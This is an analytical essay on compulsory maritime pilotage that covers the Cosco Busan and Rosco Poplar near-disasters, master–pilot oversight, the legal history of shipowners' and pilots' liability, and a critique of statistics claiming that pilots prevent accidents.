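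Investigators concluded that prescription medicines had impaired Cota's thinking. He had regular prescriptions for at least six drugs that could do this, including opiate painkillers and medicines for anxiety. His helm orders still suited the course he thought he needed, but he struggled to interpret the displays. The National Transportation Safety Board thought that he might well have completed the trip safely in clear weather, and that he would have relied less on his own judgment if the crew had taken a more active part. An attentive second person matters most when, as here, both the pilot and the conditions are worse than usual.

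The master had much of the information needed to catch the error. He knew the triangles were buoys, and he told investigators he had seen the radar beacon marking the centre of the gap. But he said that Cota had never told him which gap the ship would use, and that he had not asked. He thought the question about the triangles was asked out of curiosity, and he "was just guessing" when he answered. He gave this evidence more than a year later, under a grant of immunity, so it may be partly self-serving. But the recording confirms that he never challenged Cota's navigation.

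The master also said he had never known a captain to overrule a pilot. He had full legal authority to intervene but apparently did not think masters actually did so. The board attributed his reluctance partly to Cota's much greater local experience and partly to cultural differences in deference to authority. The experience gap is the more useful explanation because nearly every pilot knows the local water better than the master.

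In its formal finding, the board put the pilot's impaired thinking first, then the missing briefing and poor communication, and then the master's ineffective oversight. It added that the management company had not trained the crew properly and that the Coast Guard had failed to act on medical information Cota had reported. The Coast Guard's investigation blamed Cota for sailing too fast in almost no visibility and losing track of his position, according to Bunker Index's *Coast Guard releases Cosco Busan findings* (2009).

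Cota pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, negligently causing the spill and killing protected birds, and in July 2009 he was sentenced to ten months in federal prison. That was the most his plea agreement allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Case of Cosco Busan Ship Pilot*. UPI (2009) reported that the judge agreed others shared the blame, and that Cota's lawyer called him the first pilot to go to prison for a maritime accident. Prosecutors listed the lack of a master-pilot exchange among Cota's errors, although the ship had a signed checklist recording that one had taken place.

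### Rosco Poplar

The Rosco Poplar nearly ran aground for a different reason. The 225-metre bulk carrier entered Hydrographers Passage, a route through the Great Barrier Reef, in the early hours of 4 May 2022. The night was clear, and the pilot had made 1,684 passages there, while the master was making his first. The pilot had also passed four assessments since 2015 without a recorded deficiency, though the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024) found such assessments unreliable.

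This time the pilot and master held a briefing, using a checklist that covered the engine, steering, anchors and draught. They signed a second sheet about who should watch what and how to raise concerns, but never discussed its contents. The pilot had also asked for the route's waypoints to be entered into both radars, so the second mate was typing until 02:34 instead of keeping a lookout.

The ship carried three GPS receivers, but a switch sent the position from only one of them to the rest of the bridge. Both electronic charts, both radars and the transmitter that broadcast the ship's position depended on that receiver. Between 02:18 and 02:35, it began to give a false position, probably because of an antenna fault. Its accuracy reading remained acceptable, so no alarm sounded.

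The pilot had brought a portable navigation unit with its own GPS, which should have exposed the fault, but he had plugged it into the ship's transmitter in a way that made it display the transmitter's position instead. He believed the unit was independent and compared it with the ship's charts, which agreed because both showed the same false position. He then ordered headings that kept this false position on the planned track while the ship itself moved towards Bond Reef.

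At 03:01 the second mate checked the position using the range and bearing of a light, but he took both figures from the electronic chart, so the check could only confirm what the chart already showed. Ashore, the traffic service was following the position the ship broadcast, and it had closed four of its five radar stations by 2017. When its system finally raised a grounding alert, the operator took it for a software error and did not speak to the pilot for 23 minutes.

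Better evidence was available. On the radar, the echo of a nearby ship had separated from that ship's broadcast position. A light on Little Bugatti Reef, which showed white over safe water and red over danger, would have appeared red from about 02:56. The master had noticed that the ship's heading differed between the radar and the electronic charts, and he discussed it with the second mate in Mandarin for about 20 minutes. Neither mentioned it to the pilot, who did not ask what they were talking about. The master also saw a flashing white light move until it was almost directly ahead. He assumed it was not the beacon on Bond Reef and did not tell the pilot about it either.

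At 03:11 the pilot noticed that the Little Bugatti light was red and ordered a turn to starboard. Alarms sounded about a minute later. When the correct position returned at 03:13, the ship's position on the displays jumped 1,704 metres east, to less than 200 metres from Bond Reef. Ships normally pass about 1,500 metres from the reef.

The investigators found that the pilot and crew had relied solely on GPS, without checking it by radar or by eye. Researchers who study people working with AI would call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The extra screens on the bridge added no protection because they all repeated data from the same receiver. The master's doubts were probably the most valuable independent information on the bridge, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau thought he might have voiced them if the briefing had made clear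 that challenges were welcome.

The pilot turned the ship before any alarm sounded, so someone looking out of the window did catch the instrument's error, but at least 37 minutes after the ship began to go off course. Australia's maritime regulator later detained the ship until its officers completed remedial training, and technicians rewired the bridge so that different instruments could use different GPS receivers.

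### One person's orders and everyone's doubts

In *Human factors are not sidelined*, Mitchell (2026) calls the idea of a pilot in command "arguably incompatible with modern safety thinking". Angus Mitchell, chief commissioner of the bureau that investigated the Rosco Poplar, was answering a complaint that the bureau's investigations dwell on individual pilots instead of the conditions they work in. He thinks nobody can safely manage every risk on a ship's bridge alone, and that the best defence against error is a crew that will question the pilot and intervene when necessary.

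A representative of a Canadian pilots' corporation made the opposing argument to investigators in the 1990s. The representative said that a pilot's professional knowledge can bring a ship in safely even when the people on the bridge do not cooperate, for instance because they share no language, and that it would be dangerous to think good cooperation could ensure a safe passage by itself. In the Canadian survey, 23% of pilots said that language barriers often prevented an effective exchange with the master and officers on foreign ships. When that happens, the pilot can't count on them to catch mistakes and has to be skilled enough to work without their help.

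That argument justifies demanding a great deal of pilots, but it gives little reason to leave them unchecked. Cota had decades of local knowledge and still could not read the chart that morning. Pilots have good reason to fear a master who gives the helmsman contradictory orders, but Mitchell's position does not require that, because one person can give all the orders while everyone else remains free to question them. American pilots seem to have accepted this early. In 1993 their national association called for training in bridge resource management and asked licensing authorities to require it for getting and renewing a pilot's licence.

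The pilot usually has to start the conversation, because a master cannot check a plan that nobody has explained. The Canadian board recommended in 1995 that pilots obtain the master's agreement to the plan, then invite the officer of the watch to plot the ship's position and report any difference from the plan. This would take a few minutes and would give the officer a reason to speak up without seeming insubordinate.

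The board also wanted ships' officers to demonstrate skill in bridge resource management in their initial training and before renewing their certificates. Both proposals were still open after more than 30 years when the board rated the Canadian government's latest responses to them unsatisfactory in March 2026, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation M95-09* (2026) and *TSB Recommendation M95-10* (2026).

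## Who pays when a compulsory pilot makes a mistake

John Cota, the pilot of the Cosco Busan, went to prison, but someone still had to pay for cleaning up San Francisco Bay. A pilot's mistake can cost far more than a pilot earns, so the law has to divide the cost among the shipowner, the pilot, the pilot's employer and the people whose property the ship hit. How the law divides it also affects how people behave on the bridge. For example, under British law from 1812 until 1918, a master could save the shipowner money by keeping quiet.

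### The compulsory pilot defence

A person injured by a careless employee can normally sue the employer, on the grounds that the employer chose the employee and gave the orders. Shipowners argued that this did not apply to a pilot imposed on them by law, since they had not chosen him and had to let him direct the ship. The compulsory pilot defence was based on this argument, and under it the owner was not liable for damage that such a pilot caused.

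Parliament first enacted the defence in 1812. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *The China* that an English admiralty judge had held an owner responsible two years later, apparently without knowing the Act existed. By about 1840 the English courts had settled that neither the ship nor its owner had to pay if the pilot alone was at fault. Parliament re-enacted the rule several times, and under section 633 of the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* an owner or master was not "answerable to any person whatever" for damage due to the "fault or incapacity" of a compulsory pilot in charge of the ship.

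The injured party could still sue the pilot, but a Member of Parliament said in 1913 that the most anyone could recover that way was £100 (Hansard, 1913). The owners of barges, small craft and docks bore losses that sometimes ran to thousands of pounds.

Whether an injured party had a remedy could depend on facts unrelated to the accident. An official memorandum of 1868, printed in *Despatches from the Secretary of State*, gives the hypothetical case of two ships that sail from Havre to London, take pilots at Dungeness and collide. One master has passed a pilotage examination, so the law does not require his ship to take a pilot, and its owner must pay if the ship is at fault. The other master has not passed, "perhaps purposely", so his ship must take a pilot and its owner pays nothing. Owners therefore had a financial reason to prefer masters who had not passed the examination.

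### How silence could save money

English courts thought the defence unjust and interpreted it narrowly. The owner had to prove that the pilot was actually in charge and solely at fault. If the master or crew had contributed to the accident in any way, the owner was liable. This helped some of the injured, but it also made intervention risky, because a master who countermanded the pilot and then hit something had contributed to the accident.

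Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steamer is approaching a barge, and a collision would do £10,000 of damage to the barge and none to the steamer. The pilot's order carries a 20% risk of collision, but the master has an alternative that carries a 10% risk. If the master says nothing and a court would blame only the pilot, the steamer's owner can expect to pay nothing. If the master intervenes and a court would blame him for any collision, the owner can expect to pay 10% of £10,000, or £1,000. Without the defence, the owner could expect to pay £2,000 if the master said nothing and £1,000 if he intervened, so intervening would be both safer and cheaper.

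Possible damage to the steamer itself gives its owner a reason to prefer intervention, because silence makes that damage twice as likely. In this example, intervention costs the owner less than silence if a collision would cost the steamer more than the £10,000 it would cost the barge. The incentive to stay silent was therefore strongest when a large ship might hit something small, such as the barges whose owners' losses came up repeatedly in Parliament.

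The decided cases only partly fit this account. *"Compulsory Pilotage" a system in need of reform* (Manjezi, 1999), a South African law dissertation, cites *The Lochlibo*, an English ruling of 1850 that interfering with the pilot was no part of the master's duty. In *The Prinses Juliana*, a 1936 case, the judge required a master who had taken over from a pilot to show that he was justified. But in *The Inyathi*, a South African case of 1913, the court thought the owner would have been liable even under English law, because the master had failed to protest against the pilot's unseamanlike orders. The defence gave masters a reason to stay silent mainly when the pilot's order was doubtful but not plainly wrong, which is also when a question from the master would do the most good.

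It is much harder to know how many masters responded to the incentive. Leslie Scott, a lawyer and MP who had represented Britain at an international conference on collisions, told Parliament that the defence weakened the master's sense of responsibility, and said the chairman of the Cunard line agreed. These were informed opinions, but nobody in the debate counted accidents. Masters also had reason to be careful because an accident could put their lives, ships and jobs at risk.

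The effect on lawsuits is better documented. According to the 1868 memorandum, the admiralty court spent its time on whether a pilot had been compulsory, whether he had been in charge, and whether he or the crew had made the mistake, instead of on which ship was in the wrong. To avoid a large bill, an owner needed witnesses who would blame the pilot, and the memorandum predicted "equally endless false swearing" alongside the endless litigation.

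### The debate of 1913

In 1888 a parliamentary committee had called for the defence to be abolished. A later committee found the hardship to innocent people "so universally admitted" that more evidence was unnecessary. In 1911 the government introduced a bill to end the defence, but the bill lapsed. Its successor came before the House of Commons in February 1913 without that provision, and backbenchers moved to restore it.

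Holt, the MP for Hexham, opposed them as unfair. He argued that compulsory pilots protected other river users and the harbour, since a voluntary pilot was enough for the ship's own purposes. He also argued that the shipowner was as innocent as the barge owner. If he was right about the purpose of compulsion, however, the defence had the strange result that the people the pilot was there to protect bore the loss when the pilot failed.

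Holt also objected that masters would stop obeying pilots if owners had to pay for pilots' mistakes, and that a pilot might be "ordered into the saloon" while still collecting his fee. Watson Rutherford agreed, and thought it would be more honest to abolish compulsory pilotage. Scott replied that most maritime countries already made owners pay, yet still required pilots. In those countries, compulsion ensured that someone with local knowledge was on board, and the master remained responsible for using it.

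Both sides expected masters to intervene more once owners were liable. Masters still rarely overrule pilots, so any increase was apparently small or did not last. British pilots also kept the conduct of the ship. Holt's fear was therefore exaggerated, but the supporters of abolition probably hoped for too much. Making owners liable removed one reason for a master to stay silent, but pilots still knew the local waters better, and challenging an expert was still awkward.

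The reform had a delayed start because British shipowners wanted an international limit on their total liability in exchange for giving up the defence. Governments had agreed at Brussels in 1910 that a ship should be liable for its compulsory pilot's fault. Holt objected that setting a date would ruin the bargain, because foreign governments could wait five years. Parliament still set a date in section 15 of the *Pilotage Act, 1913*, which made an owner answerable "in the same manner as he would if pilotage were not compulsory" from 1 January 1918, or earlier if an international convention required it.

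The courts still had to decide whether a pilot's mistake also counted against an owner who was suing someone else. In October 1941 the steamship Tower Field grounded in the approach to Workington under a compulsory pilot, damaging the ship and the harbour. The trial judge blamed only the pilot. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database of maritime cases, the Court of Appeal sided with the owner because the harbour authority had failed to give the pilot essential information about the channel, and because the pilot was not the owner's servant in a contract claim. Manjezi reports that the House of Lords later read "answerable" more broadly, making owners responsible for damage to their own ships as well as to other people's property.

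Today, under section 16 of the *Pilotage Act 1987*, the fact that pilotage is compulsory "shall not affect any liability of the owner or master".

### An American ship can owe what its owner does not

American law distinguishes between the ship and its owner, so Scott was only partly right when he told Parliament that the United States also left responsibility with the ship's side.

In *The China*, the brig's owners sued the steamer itself. Maritime law allows this because a collision creates a lien on the ship at fault, a claim that stays with the ship whoever owns it. A court can enforce the lien by having the ship sold. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not matter who had hired the pilot, since the claim was against the ship. The court also thought the result fair because the pilot worked for the ship's benefit, its owner paid him, the master could displace him in an emergency, and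 the ship had entered the port voluntarily. It added that a remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion".

*Homer Ramsdell* (1901) arose from an accident in December 1892, when the French liner La Bretagne struck a pier in New York harbour and did more than $13,000 of damage. The compulsory pilot was solely at fault, and the crew had carried out his orders promptly. Admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage on land, so the pier's owner sued the shipping company under common law, where the company's liability depended on whether the pilot was its servant. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that he was not, because the company had been forced to take him, and the pier's owner lost.

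The two rulings are consistent because *The China* is about whether the law treats the ship itself as the wrongdoer, while *Homer Ramsdell* is about whether the ship's owner is responsible for the pilot. The difference matters most when a ship is worth less than the damage it causes. In a hypothetical case, a ship worth $10 million does $15 million of damage through its compulsory pilot's fault alone. The injured party can recover up to $10 million from the sale of the ship, but can't pursue the owner's other assets for the remaining $5 million. If the ship sinks, the injured party may recover nothing.

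The distinction also depends on how strongly the law compels a ship to take a pilot. In *Homer Ramsdell*, the court explained that earlier rulings against owners came from places such as Pennsylvania, with its half-fee. Taking a pilot there was legally voluntary, so the pilot was the owner's servant. The same mistake could therefore leave an owner personally liable in Philadelphia but not in New York. *Protection of Pilots*, a 2026 note in a Tulane University maritime law journal, states essentially the same rule for American law today.

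Some states have changed the pilot's legal position by statute. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 88.16.118* makes a pilot who boards a ship "a servant of the vessel and its owner and operator", which appears to remove the basis on which the owner escaped liability in *Homer Ramsdell*. Under Washington's 1981 law, as the legislature recorded it, pilots' services were "advisory in nature only" and shipowners agreed to cover claims against pilots. Lawmakers can evidently use such wording to decide who pays, so a statute that calls a pilot an adviser is weak evidence of who directs the ship.

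### What pilots and their employers pay

Pilots themselves usually pay very little. Most of the limits below apply only to ordinary negligence.

| Jurisdiction | Most that a pilot owes for one accident |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £1,000 plus the pilotage charge |
| Ireland (1996 Act) | A bond of up to £100 plus the pilotage charge |
| Texas | $1,000 |
| Maine, South Carolina, Washington | $5,000 |
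| Alaska | $250,000 |
| Italy | €1 million |
| Louisiana | Nothing, unless the pilot was grossly negligent or wilfully at fault |

The American figures come from *Protection of Pilots*, and the Irish one from the *Harbours Act, 1996*. In the American states and Italy, a pilot who commits wilful misconduct or is grossly negligent or reckless loses the protection. Alaska also lifts its cap for some mistakes for which the licensing board must discipline the pilot, according to FindLaw. The British limit has no stated exception for gross negligence, but it protects only an authorised pilot. *Legal opinion piloting oversize vessels*, published in the British pilots' magazine *The Pilot*, warns that a pilot who takes a ship larger than the licence allows could therefore face unlimited damages.

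Under Louisiana's rule, it can be hard to make a pilot pay anything. In January 2019 the Strandja was preparing to leave an anchorage on the Mississippi under a compulsory pilot. As the crew raised one of its two anchors, the ship drifted about 300 feet outside the anchorage, and a barge in a passing tow hit its bow. A jury blamed the pilot and the ship's side equally and set the damages at $114,000. In 2023 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had used too low a standard of proof. The tow's owner had to prove gross negligence by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

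Other states let the pilot pass the cost of claims back to the ship. OregonLaws' *ORS 776.520* sets out terms under which a ship's master, owners and operators cover claims against the pilot. California required owners to cover claims for a pilot's negligence, and a federal court upheld that requirement in 2010 in a case involving Cota. Under American law, Cota could thus go to prison for negligence while the shipowner had to cover his civil liability for it.

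The law can also cap what a pilot's employer owes. A British harbour authority that employs pilots owes at most £1,000 for each pilot it employs, or £50,000 if it employs 50, unless the authority itself was guilty of serious misconduct. Authorising a pilot does not by itself make the authority liable. The *Pilotage Act 1983* had set the limit at £100 per pilot, a figure dating from 1936. Manjezi wrote in 1999 that in South Africa neither the pilot nor the state-owned company that employed the pilot was liable for the pilot's negligence. The Maine Legislature's *Pilot Liability* (1999) protects pilots from claims over one another's mistakes.

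Italy went furthest in the other direction. Under the Italian Parliament's *Legge 1 dicembre 2016, n. 230* (2016), a pilot is liable for damage caused by the pilot's inaccurate information or directions, up to €1 million per event regardless of how many people suffer loss. Pilots must carry insurance up to that limit and may not work without it. The shipowner remains liable, so claimants gain a second source of compensation.

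### Why the shipowners' insurers left pilots alone

P&I clubs, the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities to others, pay most of these bills. In 2020 they decided against sharing them with pilots, though they would seem to have the most to gain from it. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Report on P&I claims involving vessels under pilotage 1999-2019* said it was not "appropriate or feasible" to put significant liability on pilots or pilotage bodies. The clubs reasoned that every piloted ship would pay for the new insurance, though nearly all arrive safely, while the clubs would recover too little to make much difference. They also considered it unrealistic to expect enough countries to change their laws.

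The refusal carries some weight because it appears to go against the clubs' interest. The clubs didn't reach it wholly independently, since the pilots' international association commented on a draft and they took its comments into account. They may also have considered that their members would end up paying for pilots' insurance through higher fees.

The argument about cost is weaker than it sounds. The clubs recorded about $1.82 billion of large claims involving pilot error over 20 years and estimated that pilots handle roughly 3.4 million ship movements a year, or about $27 a movement. That leaves out smaller claims and an insurer's expenses, but the owners of most large ships could afford several times as much. Rare disasters are a bigger problem, because one claim exceeded $200 million and no small association of pilots could insure itself against that. The more basic problem is that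 shipowners already buy this cover, so transferring liability would mostly move the same money from one policy to another.

The clubs preferred to investigate serious accidents jointly with pilotage bodies, "without appointing blame". They had paid for pilots' errors for two decades without systematically finding out what caused them, and they admitted that most of their records contained no account of what had happened or why. A shipowner generally has to pay when a ship hits a fixed structure, regardless of fault, so a claims handler concentrates on reducing the bill and may never learn what went wrong.

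### Would paying make pilots more careful?

The Sea Empress, a tanker of about 147,000 tonnes, grounded in 1996 in an accident widely blamed on pilot error. According to Manjezi, tanker owners then lobbied to end pilots' immunity from liability, believing that liability was a powerful incentive to take care. They also complained that they had to accept pilots without knowing their records. Pilots answered that liability would not improve their performance and would make pilotage more restrictive and expensive.

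A required role can be real even if its holder never pays for mistakes, contrary to a stronger version of the owners' argument. A pilot who owes no damages can still keep a ship off a rock if they know where it is. Liability affects how carefully pilots use their knowledge and authority, but it can't give them either. The owners' argument is more plausible as a claim that pilots who never pay damages will take too little care.

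Damages can only deter conduct that a pilot chooses. Cota might have decided not to sail if he had faced a large personal bill, but he did not choose to misread the electronic chart. The threat of damages does little to prevent such a mistake, except by making pilots more careful beforehand about rest, medicines and briefings. The British rule on oversized ships is better suited to deterrence, because a pilot can easily check a ship's length before boarding.

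A liable pilot also has to be able to pay. The average large claim in the clubs' records was about $1.7 million, which would bankrupt most individuals, so serious liability requires insurance. The insurer then pays for the mistake, and the pilot notices at most a higher premium. Italy's rule could still have a strong effect, because a pilot who could not get insurance could not work. But the insurer would then be something like a second licensing body, and the threat to the pilot would be losing a career rather than paying damages.

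Pilots already face that threat from the bodies that license them. Under the *Pilotage Act 1987*, a British pilot can also go to prison for up to two years for seriously endangering the ship or anyone aboard, whether deliberately, by neglect of duty, or under the influence of drink or drugs. The offence does not cover harm to a barge that the ship runs down. Pilots' concern for their own safety is a limited incentive. Climbing the ladder is dangerous however well they navigate, so it gives them no extra reason to navigate well. A grounding does put the pilot at risk, but someone high on the bridge of a container ship is usually much safer than the crew of a small boat in front of it. Together, these incentives make the case for large damages doubtful, but they are weaker where most of the harm falls on people outside the ship.

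Heavy liability could also make pilots too cautious. A pilot who would pay for an accident but not for a delay has a reason to refuse any doubtful passage, even when waiting would cost the ship and port far more than the risk justifies. Some refusals would be correct, like the decisions of other pilots to wait when the Cosco Busan sailed. But a pilot protecting personal savings would probably refuse many safe passages too.

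The most serious objection is that people who may have to pay have a reason to hide what happened. The false testimony of the nineteenth century directly supports this, and the master of the Cosco Busan gave his account only under a grant of immunity. Washington tries to reduce the problem by protecting pilots from civil claims based on their reports of accidents, near misses or one another's performance, unless they knowingly report something false. The same law sets a low limit on damages. The objection also applies to criminal penalties, because prison is likely to discourage candour at least as much as damages would.

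The case for more liability is strongest for pilots' employers. A shipowner can train the crew to challenge a pilot but usually can't choose the pilot, and the pilot can seldom pay for the damage. A harbour authority that employs pilots can select, train and roster them, and could dismiss those who repeatedly make poor decisions. It could also insure itself more easily than a pilot could. A higher liability limit for the authority would give it a financial reason to prevent accidents without threatening any pilot with ruin. But the authority too might then become less willing to share what it knew after an accident.

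## Whether compulsory pilots prevent accidents

The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose insurers pay for pilots' mistakes, recorded 1,046 accidents between February 1999 and February 2019 that a pilot's error caused or contributed to and that each cost more than $100,000. Claims for these accidents totaled $1.82 billion. These figures do not show whether pilots make ships safer, because they exclude the accidents that pilots prevented.

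### What the insurers counted

In 630 of the cases, or 60%, a ship struck an object such as a dock, a crane or a bridge. Another 327 were collisions between ships, 81 were groundings, and 8 involved damage from a ship's wash. Strikes on objects are the most common partly because pilots are usually aboard when a ship arrives at or leaves a berth. Groundings cost the most on average, about $2.35 million each, and a quarter of them happened in the Suez Canal.

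The clubs warned that the data had gaps. The records give no account of most of the accidents. Each club also judged for itself which claims involved pilot error, so the total may leave some out. Fewer clubs sent in claims for 2017 and 2018, so the apparent improvement in those years may not be real.

The clubs estimated 3.4 million piloted movements a year, starting from 4.1 million ship arrivals worldwide in 2018. They left out passenger ships, many of which are ferries that need no pilot, and took off another 10% for ships with exemptions. They then doubled the result, because a ship that arrives also departs. They report 30 incidents for 2018 in their text and 34 in their table, so the rate was one in 113,000 or one in 100,000 movements. Both rates are probably too low, since the clubs compared claims against their own members with the movements of all ships, including those insured elsewhere.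 With the 20-year average of 52 incidents a year, the rate is about one in 65,000.

Counts that include smaller events give much higher rates. IMPA's *Maritime Pilots and Pilotage* (2022), a set of seminar slides, lists 99.95% of pilotage as free of incidents, or one incident in 2,000. The clubs' report reprints a 2016 survey by the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' body, in which about 4% of responses (one in 25), mostly from masters and officers, mentioned an incident or near miss with a pilot aboard.

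None of these rates measures how many accidents pilots prevent. Suppose pilots cause one claim a year at each of two ports, but prevent fifty accidents a year at the first and none at the second. The insurers' records for the two ports would be identical. Telling the ports apart would require knowing how often similar ships have accidents without pilots, and few ships sail without them where pilotage is compulsory.

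### Waters where some ships went without

*Analysis of the Impact of Exemption from Pilotage* (Gucma and Łazuga, 2019) found usable data for only four places where ships had sailed both with and without pilots: the Danish straits, the Great Barrier Reef, the Bosporus and Tokyo Bay. Drawing on three earlier studies, it gave average reductions of 60% for groundings, 55% for collisions and 82% for impacts with fixed objects. Reductions reported in the literature it reviewed ranged from 50% to 80% for groundings and from 25% to 60% for collisions.

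They used these averages to predict what would happen if ships between 60 and 90 metres long no longer needed a pilot on the waterway to the Polish port of Szczecin. If pilots prevent a share R of the accidents that would otherwise happen, the accidents that still happen with pilots aboard are the remaining share, 1 − R. Therefore:

accidents without a pilot = accidents with a pilot / (1 − R)

The waterway had 4.36 groundings a year between 2004 and 2014. Gucma and Łazuga attributed 60% of them, or 2.6 a year, to ships of this size, in line with these ships' share of traffic. With R at 0.60, the formula gives 2.6 / 0.40 = 6.5 groundings a year without pilots, 3.9 more than with them. That is an increase of about 150%. Gucma and Łazuga reported it as 248%, which is roughly the new total as a percentage of the old one.

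The result depends heavily on R. A 50% reduction would mean 2.6 extra groundings a year and an 80% reduction would mean 10.4. Both reductions are within the range in the literature. The formula also assumes that pilots help as much at Szczecin as they did elsewhere. Gucma and Łazuga expected them to help more, because the channel is only three to five times as wide as a ship and traffic controllers ashore cannot give navigational assistance there. That seems right for a master on a first visit, but less convincing for the master of a small ship that calls every week, who may know the channel nearly as well as a pilot.

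The IMPA slides report much larger effects in two of the same waters. According to figures Denmark gave the IMO in 2005, none of the 1,743 ships that took a pilot through the Great Belt grounded, while the 67 that went without one had 6.3 groundings. The fraction comes from adjusting two sets of records to cover the same length of time. At the unpiloted ships' rate, the piloted ships would have had about 164 groundings, so chance can't explain the difference.

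In the Istanbul Strait, which is another name for the Bosporus, about half of all ships take a pilot. Between 2006 and 2017 there were 300,405 passages with a pilot and 287,033 without. The accident records cover a slightly longer period:

| Accidents in the Istanbul Strait, 2004–2019 | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Struck a fixed object | 13 | 192 |
| Struck another ship | 3 | 47 |
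| Grounding | 9 | 64 |
| Fire | 1 | 17 |
| Sinking | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 329 |

In their slides, the consultants calculated that ships without a pilot were 13.5 times as likely to have an accident. Adjusting for ship size raised the ratio to 59. They had good reason to adjust, because large ships are harder to handle and nearly always take a pilot, which makes pilots look less useful than they are. But they had only 72 accidents sorted by ship size, and their ratio is exactly 59.0 in every size group, which looks like an assumption rather than a finding.

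A ratio of 59 is equivalent to a 98% reduction, the measure Gucma and Łazuga use. They estimate a 60% reduction for groundings, which is a ratio of only 2.5. Estimates that differ this much for some of the same waters can't all be measuring the effect of a pilot.

### Whether the ships were alike

The fires in the Istanbul table help test whether ships with and without pilots were otherwise alike, because a pilot has little influence over whether a ship catches fire. If they were alike, the two groups should have had similar numbers of fires, but 17 of the 18 fires were on ships without a pilot, which is very unlikely to be chance. The imbalance is about as large as the one for collisions and larger than the one for groundings.

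Something other than pilots must therefore have made a big difference. The ships without pilots may have been older or in worse repair, or the records may include ships at anchor, which had no reason to have a pilot aboard. Eighteen fires are too few to measure the difference precisely. But if the same cause explains most of the other accidents, the Istanbul figures are little evidence that pilots prevented accidents.

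The Great Belt comparison has a similar weakness. The 67 ships without pilots were 3.7% of the total, and their owners had ignored the IMO's recommendation. Like the shadow-fleet tankers of recent years, these ships may have been in worse condition than the rest. Their grounding rate of one in eleven is also so high that the records may have missed some ships that arrived safely without a pilot.

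Self-selection can also make pilots look less useful than they are, if the masters who decline a pilot are regular callers who know the waters, like those with exemption certificates. Such masters may have been common on small ships in the Istanbul Strait, where fewer than a third of ships under 100 metres took a pilot.

Most of the data are old. The Tokyo Bay research dates from the 1970s, the Bosporus data that Gucma and Łazuga cite end in 2003, and some of the Danish data end in 1994. Since then, ships have gained satellite positioning and electronic charts, and many straits now have traffic control from shore. If these help masters without pilots more than masters with them, pilots prevent fewer accidents now than they once did. Traffic control also complicates any comparison over time. According to the IMPA slides, accidents in the Turkish straits fell as more ships took pilots, but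 total traffic was falling too, and better traffic control would also have reduced accidents.

Pilots probably prevent groundings in places as difficult as the Great Belt, where local knowledge should help. But the ratios of 13.5 and 59 are too high to be believable as the effect of pilots alone. The pooled 60% comes from the same kind of comparison, so it may also be too high.

A change in the law would provide better evidence. When Australia made pilots compulsory in the Torres Strait in 2006, some shipowners had to take pilots they would previously have declined. Comparing the same ships before and after the change would remove much of the self-selection, though there might be too few groundings to settle the question. A new Danish study could also use a bigger sample than 67, since about 18,000 oil tankers and cargo ships passed through Danish waters in 2021, according to Denmark's national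 audit office, Rigsrevisionen (2022).

### The Canadian pilots' cost-benefit study

The consultancy TEMS estimated the monetary value of pilotage in a study for the Canadian Marine Pilots' Association. The version in the IMPA slides puts the benefits at C$7.8 billion and the cost at C$256 million, a ratio of about 31 to 1. An earlier presentation, TEMS's *Marine Pilotage in Canada* (2022), gave a ratio of 22 to 1, and Gucma and Łazuga quote 300 to 1 from a 2017 version.

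Nearly nine-tenths of the C$7.8 billion is the cost of accidents that pilots supposedly prevent. To estimate it, the consultants needed the accident rate that Canadian ships would have without pilots, which nobody can observe. They started with the rate for Denmark's Great Belt and took 3.4%, the bottom of the statistical range around it. They then divided that by ten so that their model's predictions would roughly match a government forecast of oil spills from tankers.

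The consultants also assumed that pilots make an accident 44 times less likely. The Danish data cannot give an exact ratio, because no piloted ship grounded. The figure is close to the unpiloted rate of 9.4% divided by 0.21%, the highest rate the consultants thought compatible with the absence of groundings among piloted ships. They assumed that tugs make an accident a further 12 times less likely, and multiplied the two factors to get 528.

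The earlier presentation describes 528 as the factor by which risk falls compared with having no pilots, but a ship without a pilot could still hire tugs. Suppose the consultants used 528 to calculate the whole C$7.0 billion in avoided accidents. If we keep Canada's actual accident rate the same but assume that ships without pilots would still use tugs, the saving falls to about C$570 million. Replacing the factor of 44 with Gucma and Łazuga's 60% reduction lowers it to about C$20 million, far less than pilots cost. The study's result depends almost entirely on its assumption about how many accidents pilots prevent, so it cannot be evidence of that number.

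The remaining C$840 million is for productivity, such as pilots' work on getting larger ships through the channel to Montreal. That alone is more than the C$256 million cost of pilotage, but the two figures may not be comparable. The earlier presentation counted the productivity gains over 20 years, while the cost appears to be for a single year.

The pilots' association had an interest in a high figure, and it cited the study in evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and the consultants disclosed the tenfold cut, which went against their client's interest. But when they revisited the study for the pilots' seminar in 2022, they questioned that same cut, which they now thought might have been too cautious. They did not ask whether the 67 Danish ships were typical. A sponsor can influence which assumptions get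 questioned even when all the numbers are reported honestly.

### Why a clean record proves so little

Transport Canada's *Pilotage Act Review Final Report* (2018) concluded that "the safety record demonstrates that the nation's pilotage system is safe". The system includes ships, crews, channels, buoys and tugs as well as pilots, so a good record does not show which of them is responsible.

Establishing that an accident rate is low also takes a great many passages. Suppose that every passage carries the same small risk, p, of an accident. The chance that n passages in a row are accident-free is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n accident-free passages, we can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 accident-free passages. The 1,743 accident-free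 passages through the Great Belt show only that the risk with a pilot was below about 1 in 580.

Canadian pilots carry out over 50,000 assignments a year, according to Transport Canada's *Pilotage Act Review discussion*, so the whole country would need up to six years to reach 300,000 assignments without an accident. The Great Lakes authority, which had 7,020 assignments in 2016 by Transport Canada's count, would need 43 years. Its safety record that year was 99.99%, which works out at one incident. A second would have lowered it to 99.97%.

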